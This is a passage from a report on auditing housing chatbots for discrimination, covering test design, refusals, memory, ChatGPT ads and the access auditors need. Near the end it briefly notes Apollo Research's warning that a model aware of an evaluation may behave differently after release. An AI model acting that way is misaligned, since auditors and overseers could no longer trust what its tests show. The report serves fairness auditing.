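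A company could calculate what share of a neighborhood's recommendations went to Black users and compare it with the Black share of everyone who asked about that city. But people ask for different things. If Black users more often wanted to live near downtown, the shares would differ even if the chatbot ignored race. In an experiment, the requests are the same, but the auditor decides how many carry each cue. An "eligible ratio" of 50 percent would then describe the auditor's design and not a population. An auditor needs another standard of comparison, and there are three obvious candidates:

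| Standard | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Equality between identity arms | Different recommendations for different groups | Bad recommendations that every group receives |
| A baseline with no identity cue | Which group's recommendations changed | Bias already present in the default answer |
| A fixed candidate pool | Better options that the model left out | Steering in the search that produced the pool |

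Equality between arms is the closest to a traditional paired test, but a chatbot can pass by serving everyone badly. Lo's models treated identity groups almost equally but often passed over a better apartment in the same pool. A developer could also close a gap by giving the favored group worse recommendations, which is possible with Meta's system too.

Adding an arm with no racial cue helps explain a gap. Suppose the recommended neighborhoods have an average opportunity score of 2.0 for white users, 1.9 for users with no stated race and 0.5 for Black users. Compared with the no-cue arm, the scores changed mainly for Black users. However, that arm isn't necessarily neutral. Llama and OLMo predicted that nearly all users without a cue were white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". If a model treats an unidentified user as white, the no-cue arm is effectively a second white arm, and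 an auditor who takes its recommendations as correct makes white users the standard for everyone else. The extra words in a cue can also change the answer regardless of race, so the auditor should include another arm with an irrelevant note, such as that the user prefers short replies.

A fixed pool shows what the model could have recommended, but the auditor's choices determine what is in it. Lo first considered including only apartments within 800 meters of a station, a common limit in transport research. This would have removed 11 percent of the listings, which were $600 a month cheaper at the median and concentrated in the outer boroughs. Lo extended the limit to 1,200 meters, which kept nearly 95 percent. Even so, 37.3 percent of the final listings were in Manhattan, which has 26.2 percent of the city's rented homes, and only 11.7 percent were in the Bronx, which has 19.0 percent. A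 model that tended to send one group to the Bronx would have fewer chances to do so with this pool.

An audit can use all three standards together. The model chooses from the same pool in every arm, including one without a cue, and the auditor then repeats the requests without a list to test the model's own search. Lo also describes a way to apply the idea of a fixed pool to finished products. An earlier audit of AI assistants in Bali compared their recommendations with a census of all 4,776 places to eat and drink in two areas. The assistants never mentioned 85.6 percent of them. A similar census of housing would be harder, because homes go on and off the market every day.

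### When the answer should change

Some traits should affect a recommendation. A wheelchair user who needs a step-free entrance should get a different list from someone who can use stairs. The auditor can separate the trait from the need by sending two requests for a step-free entrance, one from a user who mentions a wheelchair and one from a user who mentions a heavy cargo bike. The two lists should match. A third request with no access need shows whether the chatbot takes the requirement into account.

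This works only if the auditor knows which homes are accessible. Listings often leave out accessibility features, so Lo's rules treat a missing detail as unknown, neither meeting nor breaking a requirement. For an audit of access needs, someone would have to check the entrances of the homes in the pool.

A voucher is harder to separate from its practical consequences because it affects what a renter can pay. Lo proposed judging any change in the recommendations by whether it makes them better or worse on the renter's own criteria. Suppose the chatbot offers a renter without a voucher an apartment for $2,700 that is 15 minutes from work, and offers a voucher holder one for $2,300 that is 20 minutes away. Neither apartment is better on both rent and commute, so the chatbot may be adapting to a smaller budget. But if it offers the voucher holder an apartment for $2,700 that is 30 minutes away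 when the $2,300 one is available, the voucher holder is getting worse service.

This rule can't detect every kind of steering. A chatbot could send all voucher holders to poorer neighborhoods by always choosing the cheapest apartments with longer commutes, and none of those choices would count as worse. So the auditor also needs to compare neighborhoods and include renters with the same total budget, some with a voucher and some without.

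Race itself rarely changes which homes are suitable. A user may want something connected with their identity, such as a Korean-language church nearby, and a chatbot can reasonably help with that, but it shouldn't assume the preference when the user hasn't mentioned it. The auditor can include the request for a nearby church in every arm, since anyone might want to live near one.

A chatbot can also treat people differently by refusing to answer. A developer may train a model to avoid discussing schools or crime for fear of steering, although HUD's April 2026 letter told human agents that they may discuss both. If the chatbot gives school test scores to most parents but declines when a mother says she is Black, a precaution meant to prevent discrimination has denied her useful information. If it declines for everyone, the audit will find no difference between groups, even though all parents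 lose that information.

Lo expected identity cues to cause more refusals but found no refusals in any arm. The check searched the first 600 characters of each answer for typical phrases of refusal or caution. It probably didn't miss any outright refusals, since every usable answer included listings, but it would not detect vaguer explanations for some users. Lo's requests were also unlikely to prompt caution, because they were about rents and commutes.

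An auditor should list the facts that each request calls for, count how many of them each arm receives, and include refusals in the results. If the auditor discarded refusals, a chatbot that refused half the requests from Black users and answered the rest well would look fair.

### Testing the model or the product

Lo's audit made all its requests through programming interfaces, which let software send text directly to a model. The auditor can specify the model version and supply the same listings each time, so another researcher can repeat the test. If the answers differ, the cause is in the model or the request. But few renters use a model this way. A consumer chatbot adds hidden instructions, moderation, memory, web search and sometimes a database of listings, and any of these could create or remove a gap.

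Lo planned a small test of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini app with 20 renters, but didn't carry it out. Such a test would have some of the same problems as human testing. An apartment may disappear between two requests, and each account has a location and a history. The auditor would have to send the requests being compared at nearly the same time from the same place, assign cues to new accounts at random, and switch the order of the requests. The auditor would also have to check that each recommended home was still available, since the assistants in the Bali audit recommended 93 places that had permanently closed.

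If a chatbot leaves out a cheap apartment, an outsider can't tell whether the search failed to find it or the model received it but didn't recommend it. The product test is better for learning what users receive, and the interface test is better for finding the cause. An auditor who finds a gap in the product can try to reproduce it through the interface, first by making an open-ended request and then by supplying the listings the product showed.

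A chatbot's memory needs its own test. A stored line with a first name is easy to control, but a chatbot may store much more about someone over months of use. The auditor could hold the same series of ordinary conversations on two accounts, varying only the details that suggest a protected trait, and ask for housing advice on both a week later. If the advice differs, and the difference disappears after the auditor clears the memory, the stored details probably caused it.

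### Ads and listings inside ChatGPT

ChatGPT now has both ads and housing listings. Samad and colleagues point out that users can search for homes on Zillow from within the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT's advertising business has tens of thousands of advertisers and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue less than 200 days after its launch. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

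The older audits are directly relevant to the chatbot's ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what a user wants over several messages, runs auctions and places the ads. The platform again chooses which ads to deliver, and because ad spaces are limited, one ad displaces another. Each ad also has an eligible audience, but it is harder to define than on Facebook because it depends on what people are talking about as well as who they are.

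Advertisers can also target or exclude individual people. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) recounts that the news outlet 404 Media bought ChatGPT ads and found that it could upload e-mail addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. An advertiser needs a list of more than 25,000 entries to target the people on it, but can use a shorter list to exclude people. For housing ads, this would be a step backward from Facebook's 2019 settlement, which ended exclusion by category. A landlord could upload the contact details of a tenants' group from a mostly Black area and hide an ad from all its members.

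It isn't clear whether OpenAI accepts housing ads or places special limits on them. Its rules also change quickly. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports four changes between March and August.

If OpenAI does accept them, auditors could run paired ads much as they did on Facebook, uploading one list of Black voters and one of white voters and showing the same two ads to both. Suppose a luxury rental ad reaches 1,000 people on the white list and 500 on the Black list, while a cheap rental ad reaches 800 on each. Higher ad prices for one audience would affect both ads, so they wouldn't easily explain why only the luxury ad's reach differs. The minimum list size shouldn't be an obstacle, since Zang used lists of a million voters of each race on Facebook. Auditors would need OpenAI to report each ad's reach, and preferably the topics of the conversations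 in which it appeared. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) have already analyzed on a large scale who sees ads on the free and low-cost versions.

OpenAI says that it labels ads and that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). An auditor should record the ads and the answers separately, because two users could get the same five neighborhoods in the answer but see ads for very different apartments beneath it. To test whether ads influence answers, the auditor could compare answers to the same request with and without an ad, again repeating each request to allow for noise.

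### The access an auditor would need

Anyone can run a basic paired test on a public chatbot, but an outsider can't see which listings the software retrieved or when the developer changed the model. Official reviewers don't automatically get that information either. Guidehouse, for example, received impression totals from Meta but not the records behind them.

Reviews of AI safety have had similar limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for the evaluator METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. A fairness auditor who accepted a veto would have trouble convincing renters that the company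 would also have allowed a bad result.

A full audit of a housing chatbot would require:

- **Permission to test.** The developer would let auditors create accounts with invented identities and send large numbers of requests. The plaintiffs in the 2019 Facebook settlement won permission to test that company's ad system.
- **Stable versions.** Auditors need to rerun a request on the same version of the model, and to know when the developer changes the model, its instructions or the search system.
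- **The candidate pool.** For each test request, the auditor would receive the listings that the software found, the order in which the model received them, and any it removed. This would show whether a gap began in the search or in the recommendation.
- **Control over memory and search.** Turning each feature on and off would show which one causes a gap.
- **Totals from real use.** The developer could report how often the chatbot refuses housing questions and what kinds of identity cues users give. Auditors could then choose realistic requests without reading private conversations.
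- **Evidence of test recognition.** Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model aware of an evaluation may behave differently after its release. Anthropic already uses tools that examine a model's internal activity to score awareness of tests. An outside auditor would need the results of such tools for the fairness requests, or access to run them.
- **Freedom to publish.** The developer could check a draft for private data and security risks, but not decide whether the findings appear.

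The developer also shouldn't know which requests belong to the audit until it ends. Otherwise the developer could give them special treatment, as a landlord might if a testing group announced its visit. The auditor could deposit the list of requests with a regulator or another third party beforehand and release it afterward, so the developer can check the results against its own logs.
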